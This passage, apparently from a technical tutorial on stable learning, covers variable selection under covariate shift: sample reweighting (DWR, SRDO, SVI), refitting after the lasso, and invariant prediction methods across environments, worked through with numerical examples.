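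Yu and colleagues say that the iteration is hard to analyze theoretically, and they support its convergence only with experiments. In a simulation with 3,000 cases and ten inputs, the weights first removed much of the correlation among the five stable variables, then restored a large part of it in later rounds. The correlations between stable and unstable variables disappeared, and the unstable variables' coefficients fell towards zero and leveled off. These results come from simulated data with one strength of selection bias, so they don't guarantee convergence elsewhere.

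The mask does not exempt correlations among the unstable variables, although these are equally harmless. Yu and colleagues (2025) describe weak correlation among the unstable variables as an assumption of SVI. When they made both the stable and the unstable variables strongly correlated, SVI predicted worse than ordinary least squares in one setting with 1,000 cases.

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* does not require guessing which variables belong together. For each input, the method finds a separate set of weights that makes that input independent of the rest, and it leaves the correlations among the others alone. The analyst sets a minimum effective sample size, and the method spreads the largest weights over the other cases until the sample reaches that minimum. A higher minimum improves prediction but leaves more correlation in the data.

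### The nonlinear version

For strongly nonlinear outcomes, Yu and colleagues replace DWR with SRDO and the linear model with a neural network. This version, NonlinearSVI, learns the weights once and trains the gates once. It does not iterate because SRDO has no list of pairwise covariances to multiply by A. One could keep the probable stable variables together when shuffling the columns, but Yu and colleagues leave such feedback to future work.

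The iterative version needs less data but fails on the running example for the same reason as DWR. NonlinearSVI can detect the three-way pattern but needs enough data to make all inputs independent. Yu and colleagues tested it with 15,000 to 25,000 cases, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for the linear version.

### Choosing the penalty and the threshold

| Setting | What it controls | If too low | If too high |
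|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | The cost of each variable | Unstable variables stay | Stable variables disappear |
| Gate noise σ | How much the gates vary in training | The penalty has almost no initial effect | The initial effect weakens again, and training is noisier |
| Threshold | The gate mean a variable needs | Doubtful variables stay | Weak stable variables disappear |
| Number of rounds | How often the gates update the weights | The mask has little or no effect | Training takes longer |
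| Averaging window | How many rounds the mask reflects | One unusual round changes the mask | The mask reacts slowly |

The penalty λ is the hardest to choose. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023), which lets the gates depend on context, lists tuning as a limitation and notes that the lasso has a well-established theory for it. Values of λ also do not transfer easily between programs, because some, including that of Yamada and colleagues, divide the penalty by the number of inputs.

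Yu and colleagues choose their settings by grid search on validation data from the training environment. This can favor the wrong variables if the validation error is unweighted. In the running example, the linear model with V has a lower unweighted error on this data, so the search would choose a penalty that keeps V.

Weighting the validation data reduces this problem. Under the imperfect weights, the error is 0.99 with V and 1 without it, while dropping S1 raises the error to 2. The analyst can then choose the largest penalty whose weighted error is close to the lowest. With SRDO, the trained classifier also supplies weights for the validation cases. DWR learns a separate weight for each training case, so the analyst has to learn new weights for the validation set.

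Selecting the same variables over a wide range of penalties is reassuring. Yamada and colleagues tried λ from 0.01 to 10 on a classification problem with 5 informative inputs, 15 noisy combinations of them and 480 irrelevant inputs. Over a wide part of that range, the gates consistently selected five inputs. But such consistency does not prove that the set is right, since the lasso selects all three inputs of the unweighted running example for every λ below 0.8.

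The threshold usually matters less. Yu and colleagues report that the gate means separate clearly once training has converged, so a wide range of thresholds gives the same selection. Yamada and colleagues also saw the gates settle at 0 or 1 on synthetic data, but they warn that training until the gates settle can overfit the model when the signal is weak. They recommend stopping early in that case and using a threshold such as 0.5. *GRAFT* (2026), a model for survival times, uses the same gates and switches off their noise at prediction time, which makes its predictions reproducible.

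### Signs of a bad selection

Gate means that stay near the threshold are a warning sign, because a small change in the settings would change the selected set. A set that changes with the random starting point is another. Learned weights can differ greatly between starts, so the analyst should relearn them for each start and not just retrain the gates.

Another check, known as stability selection, is to repeat the selection on random halves of the data and count how often each variable is selected. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) builds on this method and measures how consistent the results are as a whole. Half-size samples make the weights less accurate, so some variation is normal.

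Agreement between these runs is weaker evidence than it seems. In stability selection, "stable" means selected repeatedly across samples from the same distribution. In the unweighted running example with a small penalty, V would be selected in almost every large subsample, because it predicts the outcome well throughout the training environment.

The analyst therefore also needs to check the weights. A covariance loss near zero isn't enough, as the running example shows. A better test is to train a flexible classifier to distinguish the weighted data from a copy with separately shuffled columns, using cases that were not used to learn the weights. If the classifier succeeds, some dependence remains. The iterative version keeps correlations among the selected variables, so there the analyst should shuffle those variables together as one block and the discarded variables as another block.

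A very low effective sample size is a warning even when the inputs pass this test. If 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to only 30 equally weighted ones, chance alone gives an irrelevant standardized input a coefficient of about 0.18 times the outcome's residual standard deviation. A penalty large enough to remove such coefficients would also remove stable variables with effects of that size.

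## Retraining on the selected variables

Selection already produces a fitted model, whose coefficients or gates picked out S1 and S2. DWR and SRDO use such a weighted model directly for prediction. Yu and colleagues keep only the selected variables and fit a new model on them.

One reason to retrain is that the lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients. In the previous section, two lasso fits selected exactly S1 and S2. The fit on the unweighted data gives both variables a coefficient of 0.2, and the fit under the imperfect weights gives both a coefficient of 0.9. A model that predicts b·S1 + b·S2 misses by (1 − b)(S1 + S2) + S1·S2, so its mean squared error is 2(1 − b)² + 1, which is 2.28 for the first fit and 1.02 for the second. Ordinary least squares on the same two variables gives both a coefficient of 1, which lowers the error to 1. Adding S1·S2 to the model lowers it to 0. These errors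 stay the same after the reversal because none of the models uses V.

The other reason is that weighting increases the variance of the coefficients. The imperfect weights reduce the effective sample size to 42% of the sample, so the coefficients of S1 and S2 have about 2.4 times the variance they would have without weights. In simulations by Yu and colleagues with strongly correlated stable variables, DWR's weights reduced the effective sample size to as little as a tenth of the sample.

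### Undoing the shrinkage

Statisticians studied refitting after the lasso well before work on stable learning began. Meinshausen (2007) noted that a penalty large enough to exclude irrelevant inputs shrinks the relevant coefficients too much, while a penalty chosen by cross-validation for good predictions lets in many irrelevant inputs. His relaxed lasso uses one penalty, λ, to select the variables and a second, φλ with φ between 0 and 1, to refit the model on those variables alone. Setting φ = 1 gives the original lasso, and φ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

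Liu (2026), in *Generalized Ridge Refitting for the Lasso and Prediction Improvement Bounds*, gives a formula for the full refit:

refitted coefficients = lasso coefficients + λ·Σ⁻¹·s

Here Σ is the matrix of average products of the selected inputs, and s is the vector of signs of the lasso coefficients. In the running example Σ is the identity matrix, so the refit adds λ to each coefficient, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. As long as the second fit keeps the same variables and signs, the relaxed lasso is a weighted average of the lasso and least-squares solutions, with weights φ and 1 − φ.

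Liu also splits the change in prediction error into a gain from removing the shrinkage, which is always positive, and a term that depends on the noise. For the unweighted lasso fit, the gain is 2λ² = 1.28, which is the whole difference between 2.28 and 1. The noise term matters when the lasso selects an irrelevant input by chance. Suppose the fit with λ = 0.1 also keeps an input that is unrelated to everything else but has a least-squares coefficient of 0.12 in this sample. The lasso shrinks that coefficient to 0.02, and a full refit restores it to 0.12.

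| Fit | Coefficients of S1 and S2 | Coefficient of the irrelevant input | Error above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (φ = 1) | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |
| Relaxed lasso (φ = 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.0096 |
| Least squares (φ = 0) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |

The full refit is better than the lasso here, and a partial refit is better still. *Lasso-Ridge Refitting* (2025) proposes another kind of partial refit, which penalizes the squared distance between the new coefficients and the lasso's. Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, proves that this refit improves on the lasso if λ is large relative to the noise. With a suitable second penalty, it does so whenever no selected input has an average product with the noise above about 0.47·λ. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this condition fails when the lasso has selected any input by chance alone, because such an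 input enters only if its average product with the noise is above λ. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) cites extensive benchmarks in which the relaxed lasso matched or beat MCP, a penalty designed to shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does.

*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2013) gives the standard theory of the full refit. With n observations, s relevant inputs among p, and noise of standard deviation σ, the lasso's typical root-mean-square prediction error is of order σ·√(s·log p/n). Least squares on the selected inputs has an error of the same order or smaller, with less bias. If the lasso selects exactly the relevant inputs, the refit's error falls to order σ·√(s/n), which removes a factor of √(log p), or about 2.5 for 500 inputs. The refit also converges strictly faster than the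 lasso if the selection includes all the relevant inputs and comparatively few others.

One simulation used 100 cases with 500 inputs. Five of the inputs were relevant, and every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5. When the five coefficients were very small, the lasso and the refit performed about equally well. At intermediate sizes, the refit was significantly better.

Belloni and Chernozhukov's result holds even when the lasso misses some relevant inputs, because it tends to miss only those with small coefficients. This robustness does not carry over to covariate shift, because they measure the error on the training inputs, where another variable can make up for a missing one.

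### Weighted or unweighted data

If the selection is correct and the new model can represent E[Y|S], training on unweighted data is better, because weights would only add variance. In the running example, this holds even for the linear model, because the independence weights leave the joint distribution of S1 and S2 unchanged.

Weights offer some protection if the selection has kept V by mistake. With the imperfect weights, a linear model on S1, S2 and V has a coefficient of only 0.1 on V. Its error is 0.85 in training and 1.17 after the reversal, compared with 0.36 and 2.92 for the unweighted fit. An analyst who doubts the selection and has to use a simple model might therefore accept the extra variance.

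If a sample of target inputs becomes available after selection, the analyst can retrain with importance weights based on the selected variables alone.

### A linear or a flexible model

Removing V protects a linear model against changes in V, but not against changes in P(S), the distribution of the stable variables. The running example doesn't show this problem, because the prediction S1 + S2 is off by exactly 1 in every case, whatever the distribution of the two signs.

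Suppose instead that S1 and S2 are independent but each is positive in 75% of the training cases. Least squares then predicts 1.5·S1 + 1.5·S2 − 0.25 and leaves a residual of (S1 − 0.5)(S2 − 0.5). The mean squared error in training is 0.75², or 0.56. If each variable is positive in only 25% of the cases in a new environment, the error rises to 1.75², or 3.06, even though the model contains no unstable variable and P(Y|X) has not changed.

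A model that includes S1·S2 has no error in either environment. The optimality theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes a learner that can approximate any conditional mean, so it does not apply to refitting a linear model when the relationship is nonlinear.

Selection reduces the amount of data such a learner needs. Twenty inputs have 190 pairwise products, but five selected variables have only 10. Five two-valued variables have 32 combinations, few enough to estimate a mean for each from a moderately large sample. The analyst can also choose among flexible models by ordinary cross-validation with less risk, because V has been removed and can't make the wrong model look good.

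In experiments, researchers often retrain with a weaker model than an analyst would choose. In their nonlinear simulations, Yu and colleagues generated the outcome with a network of 100 hidden units but retrained a network with only 10. They kept the second network small because a large enough one could have learned to rely on the stable variables without any selection. This choice was meant for comparing methods and is not a recommendation for practice.

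White's test from the first section can show whether the retrained model is still too simple, provided the trial weights vary with the selected variables. In the running example, doubling the weight of cases where both signs are positive moves the linear model's coefficients from 1 to about 1.14, but doesn't change the coefficients of the model that includes S1·S2.

### The same or fresh data

An input that the lasso selects by chance looks useful in the sample used to select it. In the running example, with a sample equivalent to 400 equally weighted cases, the omitted product S1·S2 acts as noise with variance one. The least-squares coefficients of inputs unrelated to everything else therefore vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. About one in 22 of these inputs has a coefficient larger than λ = 0.1 in size and enters the model. Refitting on the same cases with the same weights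 then adds about 0.0144 to the expected error for each such input, whereas refitting on 400 fresh cases would add 0.0025.

*Beyond Support* (2015) describes a scheme by Wasserman and Roeder that selects variables on one part of the sample, then fits least squares on the rest to test whether those variables are relevant. The second fit also gives valid standard errors, which a refit on the data used for selection does not.

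Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for selection, and weighting has already reduced the effective sample size. If the method learns its weights without outcomes, as SRDO does, an analyst can limit this loss by learning the weights on all the inputs and splitting only the outcomes. SVI's iterative version does not allow this, because its weights depend on earlier selections. Reusing the data for selection and retraining does little harm when there are few candidate inputs and a large sample, but splitting is more useful when there are hundreds of candidates.

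Fresh data from the training environment do not expose V, because a second sample would confirm its coefficient.

### What a wrong selection costs

Refitting a linear model on S1, S2 and V gives the regression from the first section, with errors of 0.36 in training and 2.92 after the reversal. Without V, the error is 1 in both environments. Keeping V therefore gives a lower average error if the analyst thinks the probability of the reversal is below 25% and otherwise expects no change.

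Retraining can make this mistake more harmful. An unweighted lasso with λ = 0.5 gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, with an error of 1.11 in training and 2.07 after the reversal. Refitting lowers the training error to 0.36 but raises the error after the reversal to 2.92, because it restores V's coefficient along with the others.

Now suppose the selection loses S2 but keeps V. As in the earlier case where nobody had recorded S2, the best prediction in training is then S1 + 0.8V + 0.8·S1·V. Write P for the product S1·S2, so that S2 = S1·P. The prediction misses by

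(S2 − 0.8·S1·V) + (P − 0.8V) = (1 + S1)(P − 0.8V)

S1 is independent of P and V, so the mean squared error is the average of (1 + S1)² times the average of (P − 0.8V)². The first average is 2. The second is 0.36 in training and 2.92 after the reversal, so the error rises from 0.72 to 5.84. With S1 alone, the error is 2 in both cases.

| Variables kept | Model | Training error | Error after the reversal |
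|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Linear | 1 | 1 |
| S1, S2 | Flexible | 0 | 0 |
| S1, S2, V | Linear | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| S1, S2, V | Flexible | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | Either | 2 | 2 |
| S1, V | Linear | 1.36 | 3.92 |
| S1, V | Flexible | 0.72 | 5.84 |

A flexible model makes V harmless only when S2 is present. Without S2, V carries information about the outcome in training, and the flexible model uses more of it than the linear one does, which makes V more harmful. When selection misses a stable variable, V acts as a proxy for it, and neither more data from the training environment nor a better learner can correct that.

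Much of the loss also doesn't show up in the training error. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) shows how well substitutes can work in a simulation with 10,000 inputs that all reflect the same hidden variables. It fitted a lasso, removed the selected inputs, fitted another lasso on the rest, and so on for five rounds. The prediction error rose only from 0.152 to 0.165 after the first removal, and to 0.279 after the fourth. An analyst who had lost the most informative inputs would have seen little change in the error, as long as the inputs kept the same distribution.

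How strict the selection should be therefore depends on the final model. With a flexible model and plenty of data, it is safer to keep a doubtful variable, because leaving out a needed variable can harm prediction far more than including an extra one. Keeping a doubtful variable is riskier with a small model or sample. In all eight variable rankings that Xu and colleagues list from their simulations, the five stable variables came first, and the sixth was one of the two inputs that biased sampling had tied to the outcome. Keeping six variables so meant including one of those two inputs, and their small network predicted worse with it.

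### The whole procedure

For an analyst with one training set, no environment labels and no target inputs, the steps from data to deployed model are:

1. List the inputs, and ask which likely influences on the outcome nobody measured. Selection cannot recover them.
2. Fit an ordinary model on all the inputs and test it for misspecification. If the sample is large and the test finds nothing, deploy this model and skip the remaining steps.
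3. Set aside validation cases. If there are many candidate inputs, also set aside cases for retraining.
4. Learn independence weights from the inputs. Use SRDO if patterns among three or more inputs are plausible, and DWR if the outcome is mostly linear and the sample is small.
5. Check the effective sample size, and check that a flexible classifier cannot distinguish the weighted data from a copy with shuffled columns.
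6. Fit a model with a sparsity penalty under the weights, and choose the penalty by weighted validation error. With SVI's iterative version, update the weights from the gates and repeat.
7. Repeat the selection with new starting points and on random halves of the data. Keep the variables that pass the threshold consistently, and decide on the doubtful ones according to the final model and the sample size.
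8. Set aside the selecting model and its weights. Fit a new model on the selected variables, normally without weights and with as much flexibility as the sample supports.
9. Refit the new model with weights that vary with the selected variables. If its coefficients or predictions change by more than chance would explain, add terms or use a more flexible model.
10. Test the model on data from other environments if any exist, then deploy it.
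11. Monitor the selected variables in use. If they move into combinations that were rare in training, collect outcomes for those cases and retrain.

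## Selecting variables when the training data carry environment labels

The procedure so far needs only a single training set. Many datasets also record the environment each case came from, such as its hospital, region or year. With these labels, the analyst can fit the same regression in each environment and test whether it changes, rather than infer from one pooled sample which relations will last.

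### A weaker assumption

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same across environments, where X is the full set of inputs. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) requires only that P(Y|S) stay the same for some subset S of the inputs, called an invariant set, so P(Y|X) may change.

Environment labels help in two cases where the minimal stable variable set failed. In one, the set included an input C that measured Y with an error variance of 1. If a second training environment uses an instrument with an error variance of 9, the best weight on C falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so comparing the environments shows that C's relation to Y is not fixed.

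In the other case, nobody had recorded S2, so the minimal stable set was {S1, V}. If the probability that V equals S1·S2 differs between two training environments, comparing them shows that V is unreliable, and the analyst can keep only S1. This works only if the distribution of the missing S2 stays the same.

The analyst must still assume that the invariance will hold in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the training data cannot confirm this.

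### Testing V in two environments

Suppose the running example has two training environments of equal size, and V equals S1·S2 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second. A linear regression on the pooled data gives V a coefficient of 0.6. Its training error is 0.64, compared with 1 without V, so ordinary validation still favors including V. After the reversal, the error rises to 2.32.

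Separate regressions in the two environments expose V:

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficient of V in each environment | Residual variance in each environment | Same relation in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 and 3 | Yes |
| S1 (or S2) | – | 2 and 2 | Yes |
| S1 and S2 | – | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| V | 0.8 and 0.4 | 2.36 and 2.84 | No |
| S1 and V (or S2 and V) | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.36 and 1.84 | No |
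| S1, S2 and V | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.36 and 0.84 | No |

In the regression on all three inputs, a test at the 5% significance level needs only about 60 cases per environment to have an 80% chance of detecting that V's two coefficients differ.

Four sets pass, including the empty one. The three methods below differ mainly in what they do with the sets that pass.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the direct causes of Y. If no environment interferes with Y itself, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables. The faster of their two versions has these steps:

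1. Choose a subset of the inputs and regress Y on it, using the pooled data.
2. For each environment, test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance there as in the other environments.
3. Correct for the number of environments, and reject the subset if the p-value is below a chosen level α.
4. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
5. Return only the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

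In the running example, the pooled regression on all three inputs has a residual variance of 0.40 in the first environment and 0.88 in the second, so step 2 detects V here too.

With probability at least 1 − α, every returned variable is a direct cause. The returned set is the intersection of all subsets that the test accepts, so it contains only direct causes whenever the test accepts the full set of direct causes. A valid test does so with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets tested, because the guarantee depends only on the test of this one set.

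However, the method often returns few variables or none. In the running example it returns none, because Y has the same mean and variance in both environments, so the empty set passes. The method correctly excludes V, but it also excludes S1 and S2. To find them, the analyst needs environments in which their distributions also differ.

Suppose S1 and S2 remain independent but are each positive in 75% of the cases in the second environment. With enough data, a test that compares linear coefficients then rejects all eight subsets, even {S1, S2}, because its coefficients are 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second. If the regressions can also include products of the inputs, only {S1, S2} and the full set pass, and their intersection is {S1, S2}. A misspecified model can thus make a stable relation look unstable, and the rejection of every subset is a sign that this may have happened.

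The method may have to test every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, but only 1,351 of these have at most three members. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the subset size in this way or first screening the inputs with a method such as the lasso. If the screening keeps all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls to 1 − 2α. The search can also stop as soon as the empty set passes.

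They tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 ordinary samples, and the other came from 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. To check a predicted cause, they tested whether the target gene's activity had become extreme in a strain that lacked the predicted gene and had been left out of the analysis. Six of the eight predictions they could check were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. The alternative methods got at most two of their top eight right. The result depended on requiring at least one subset to fit the data well, and with a looser requirement, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

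### Searching for the best invariant subset

A set of proven causes is more than an analyst needs for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also test every subset, but instead of intersecting the accepted subsets, they choose the one that predicts best:

1. Regress Y on the subset, using the pooled training data.
2. Compute the residuals on validation data, and test whether their distribution is the same in every environment. For normally distributed data, comparing variances is enough. Otherwise, a more general test checks whether the residuals are independent of the environment label.
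3. Keep the subset if the test does not reject it.
4. After testing all subsets, choose the accepted one with the lowest validation error.

In the running example, this selects S1 and S2, which give an error of 1 in every environment. The chosen set can also include effects of Y if their relation to Y did not change across the training environments.

Their main theorem is that, if S is an invariant set, predicting E[Y|S] minimizes the worst-case error over all test distributions with the same P(Y|S) and, broadly, no new combinations of values. They prove a linear version, which assumes that Y is a linear function of S plus independent noise, and a nonlinear version.

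The running example shows why the worst case favors dropping V. Let b be V's coefficient and c the correlation between V and S1·S2 in the test environment. With coefficients of 1 on S1 and S2, the error is

1 + b² − 2bc

For a positive b, the worst environment has c = −1 and an error of (1 + b)², which is smallest when b is zero. The theorem assumes an adversary who can choose any relation between V and the other inputs. If the analyst instead cares about the average error over future environments, using the pooled coefficient of 0.6 is better than dropping V whenever the average c is above 0.3.

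Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also study average error across environments, using a model where one input is an effect of Y and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. They prove that if the strength averages zero, pooled regression on all the inputs never has a lower average error than regression on the invariant set. If the average is not zero, regression on the invariant set is guaranteed to have the lower average error only when the strength varies enough. In 10,000 random settings of the zero-average model, each with two training environments, the pooled regression's error was consistently higher, and it grew as the environments became more different.

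The full search takes as much computation as invariant causal prediction. For larger problems, the proposed alternatives are to screen the inputs or use a greedy search, which moves from one subset to a similar one and tests only the subsets it reaches. The greedy search can miss the best invariant set.

### Stabilized regression and the stable blanket

In a finite sample, many subsets may pass the test and predict about equally well, so choosing just one is partly a matter of luck. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, average over them instead:

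1. Screen out inputs that do not help to predict Y, if there are many.
2. Take all subsets of the remaining inputs, or a random sample of subsets.
3. Fit a regression on each subset, and test whether the relation is the same in every environment.
4. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
5. Find the remaining subset that predicts best, and discard those that predict clearly worse. The cut-off comes from repeating the calculation on resampled data.
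6. Average the predictions of the subsets that are left, with equal weights.

A variable's importance can be measured by the share of these subsets that contain it. In the running example, only {S1, S2} remains, because S1 or S2 alone predicts much worse.

Pfister and colleagues use a causal graph to define the ideal target of this procedure, the stable blanket. The Markov boundary of Y contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The stable blanket excludes every direct effect of Y on which the shifts act directly, along with everything those effects influence. It is the smallest set of the remaining inputs given which Y is independent of the rest.

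In the earlier lung cancer example, suppose hospitals differ in how they record coughing. The stable blanket then excludes coughing, along with allergy, which was useful only for interpreting a cough. It contains smoking, genetics and fatigue. If coughing makes patients tired, fatigue is excluded too.

Pfister and colleagues prove that the conditional mean of Y given the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and that no other set with this property has a lower mean squared error. They assume that the causal graph has no cycles and stays the same across environments, and that no shift acts directly on Y. Finding the stable blanket from data also requires training environments that reveal every unstable relation.

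With environment labels, one can also tell when ordinary regression would have been good enough. Suppose Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + I + noise, where both noises have variance 1 and I is constant within each environment but varies between them. If I has mean zero and variance v across the training environments, pooled regression gives X2 a coefficient of 1/(2 + v). With v = 1, the coefficient is 1/3, and the mean squared error in a new environment with I = 10 is 11.7, compared with 1 when using X1 alone. With v = 98, the coefficient is 0.01 and the error in that environment is 0.99. Labels are therefore most useful when the shifts between training environments are large enough to detect but smaller than those in new environments.

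Their simulations had this structure, with training shifts of up to 1 and test shifts of up to 10. In 458 of 1,000 simulated datasets, the stable blanket differed from the Markov boundary. Stabilized regression still predicted well in these datasets, and did better than instrumental-variable regression, an older method that also protects against shifts of any strength. In the other 542 datasets, most methods did about equally well.

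Pfister and colleagues consider a full search infeasible beyond about 15 inputs, which have 32,768 subsets. They found that about 1,000 random subsets were often enough. In an application to the protein levels of 3,939 mouse genes, they screened the inputs down to 50 and drew 5,000 of the roughly 18 million subsets with at most six inputs.

### When the environments are too alike

All three methods treat a relation as stable until a test shows otherwise. If V agrees with S1·S2 in 90% of cases in one training environment and 88% in the other, its coefficients are 0.8 and 0.76. With 1,000 cases per environment, a test at the 5% level has only about a 30% chance of detecting this difference. It needs about 3,800 cases per environment for an 80% chance.

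If the two environments are identical, no amount of data helps, because every subset passes. The table shows what each method then selects, assuming linear regressions and unlimited data. The error after the reversal is in brackets.

| V's agreement with S1·S2 in training | Invariant causal prediction | Subset search | Stabilized regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | Nothing (3) | S1, S2 (1) | S1, S2 (1) |
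| 90% and 90% | Nothing (3) | S1, S2, V (2.92) | S1, S2, V (2.92) |

In the second row, all three methods do badly after the reversal. One returns an empty result, from which the analyst can at least see that something is wrong. The other two return a model that has passed a stability test and has a training error of 0.36.

A low significance level α makes these methods accept more unstable subsets, although it normally makes a test cautious. In the example with 1,000 cases, raising α from 5% to 10% increases the chance of detecting V from 30% to about 41%, but the test also rejects the correct set more often.

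### Making environments from one sample

An analyst without environment labels can sometimes create environments by splitting the data. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee of invariant causal prediction still holds if the split depends only on a variable that Y does not influence, directly or indirectly. A variable whose value was set before Y occurred is a natural choice.

Peters and colleagues applied this method to 4,739 American school pupils, with a bachelor's degree as the outcome. They split the pupils into two groups by whether they lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college. Of 8,192 subsets of variables, 1,565 passed the test. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. No experiment could confirm these results, and Peters and colleagues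 present them only as an illustration.

In the running example, splitting on S1 is informative even with a single training environment. When S1 is positive, Y = 1 + 2·S2, and when it is negative, Y is always −1. The coefficient of S2 therefore differs between the groups (2 and 0), which reveals the missing product S1·S2. Splitting on whether V agrees with S1·S2 would expose V directly, since its coefficient would be 1 in one group and −1 in the other, but the analyst would have to think of that three-way pattern first.

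The guarantee of Peters and colleagues does not cover a split based on prediction errors, because such a split depends on Y. In the noise-free example, separating the cases that a first model predicts badly works perfectly, because the regression with V makes its large errors exactly where V and the product differ. If Y contains noise, however, the badly predicted group also includes the cases with the largest noise. The residuals then have a different variance in the two groups even for a correct model on S1 and S2, and the test can reject the right set.

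### Recent work on larger searches and changing targets

Some recent methods avoid testing subsets one by one. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) describes one by Wu and colleagues (2025) that treats the invariant set as an unknown in a Bayesian model and is meant for data with many inputs.

Zuo and Wang themselves question whether one set should serve every environment. They consider an outcome Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is unobserved. The input X = C1 − C2 + noise does not affect Y but carries information about C1. C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. With coefficients fitted before any shift, the mean squared error is 2 for C2 alone and 1.5 for C2 and X together.

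If the mean of C1 then rises by 4, the error becomes 18 without X and 5.5 with it, so keeping X is much better. If noise instead adds 16 to the variance of X, the errors are 2 and 5.5, so dropping X is better. We can tell which shift has occurred from the inputs alone, because the first changes the mean of X and the second changes its variance.

Their method fits one model for each candidate set on the pooled training data. It then uses many labeled environments to learn how summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations, predict which set will work best. In a new environment, it can choose a set from the inputs alone. Some training environments must contain shifts that make inputs like X unreliable. In simulations and two applications, the method predicted better than using one fixed set, though the gain was small in the application to census incomes.

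Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary of the inputs is enough when a harmful shift and a harmless one affect the inputs in the same way. This happens in the running example without S2. S1 and V are independent fair signs both before and after the reversal, so one cannot tell from the inputs that V's relation to Y has changed.

In such cases, a few outcomes from the target environment can be enough to choose between the candidate sets. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear models trained on several candidate sets of variables. Finding the set that predicts best in the target takes a number of target outcomes proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidate sets and Δ is the gap in target error between the best set and the next best. This result requires plenty of training data and a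 limited shift in the inputs.

The number of target outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing among all million or so subsets of 20 inputs takes about 20 times as many outcomes as choosing between two sets with the same gap. The size of the gap matters more, since halving it doubles the number of outcomes that the procedure of Kostin and colleagues needs and may quadruple the number that simple cross-validation needs. They prove that no method can reliably pick the better of two candidates with far fewer outcomes than their procedure needs. When the gap is too small to detect, choosing the worse of the two increases the prediction error by no more than that gap.

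## Testing the pipeline on simulated and real shifts

To test whether selection has worked, researchers train a model in one environment and measure its error in many others. A held-out sample from the training environment is not enough, because using the unstable variables V lowers the model's error there.

In 2022, Yu and colleagues summarized the results by the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the error over the test environments. The first two are the average error and stability error from the first section. The papers discussed here mostly use the root mean squared error. In the running example, this error is 0.6 in training and 1.71 after the reversal for the regression with V, and 1 in both environments for the regression without V.

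None of these numbers is enough alone. A model that always predicts the mean of Y in the example has a standard deviation of 0, because it is equally bad in both environments. The mean error depends on the mix of test environments, and the regression with V would have the lower mean error if fewer than 36% of them were reversed. The maximum error depends instead on how extreme a shift the tester includes.

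### The standard simulator

Most simulated tests of these methods create their environments by biased selection. Kuang and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2020 paper:

1. Draw the stable and unstable variables from normal distributions. In the main version, the two groups are independent of each other.
2. Compute Y = f(S) + noise, where f(S) is a linear function of the stable variables plus the product S1·S2·S3.
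3. Choose a bias rate r between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1, and choose an unstable variable V to bias.
4. Keep each case with probability |r|^(−5D), where D = |f(S) − sign(r)·V|. If there are several biased variables, multiply their probabilities.

When r is positive, a case is more likely to stay in the sample if V is close to f(S). At r = 2.5, a case has a 10% chance of staying if the gap between V and f(S) is 0.5, and a 1% chance if the gap is 1. When r is negative, a case is more likely to stay if V is close to −f(S), so the correlation between V and the outcome reverses.

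The selection does not change P(Y|X) because D depends only on the inputs. If D used Y instead of f(S), the simulator would be more likely to select cases whose noise moved Y towards V, and P(Y|X) would change.

Every combination of inputs also keeps a positive chance of selection, so the support stays the same, but the overlap can be very weak. Cases with f(S) = 1 and V = −1 are about 9,500 times as frequent at r = −2.5 as at r = 2.5, while the largest ratio in the running example is 9. A training set of 1,000 cases drawn at r = 2.5 may contain none of them.

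Reversing the sign of r leaves the distribution of the stable variables unchanged when V is independent of them before selection, as in the running example. Changing the size of r affects that distribution, because it changes how often cases with a large f(S) stay in the sample. So even a linear model that uses exactly the stable variables can have a slightly different error in each environment.

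The simulated problem is easier for the methods than some real problems would be, because the simulator records every stable variable and links V to the linear part of f(S) as well as to the product. DWR or SVI could therefore score well here and still fail on a three-way pattern like the one in the running example.

### Selection with the true number of variables given

Xu and colleagues tested how well weighted regressions find the stable variables. Their data had ten inputs, five of them stable, and they biased two of the unstable ones. The outcome was a linear function of the stable variables plus either the output of a small random neural network or a quarter of the product of the first three.

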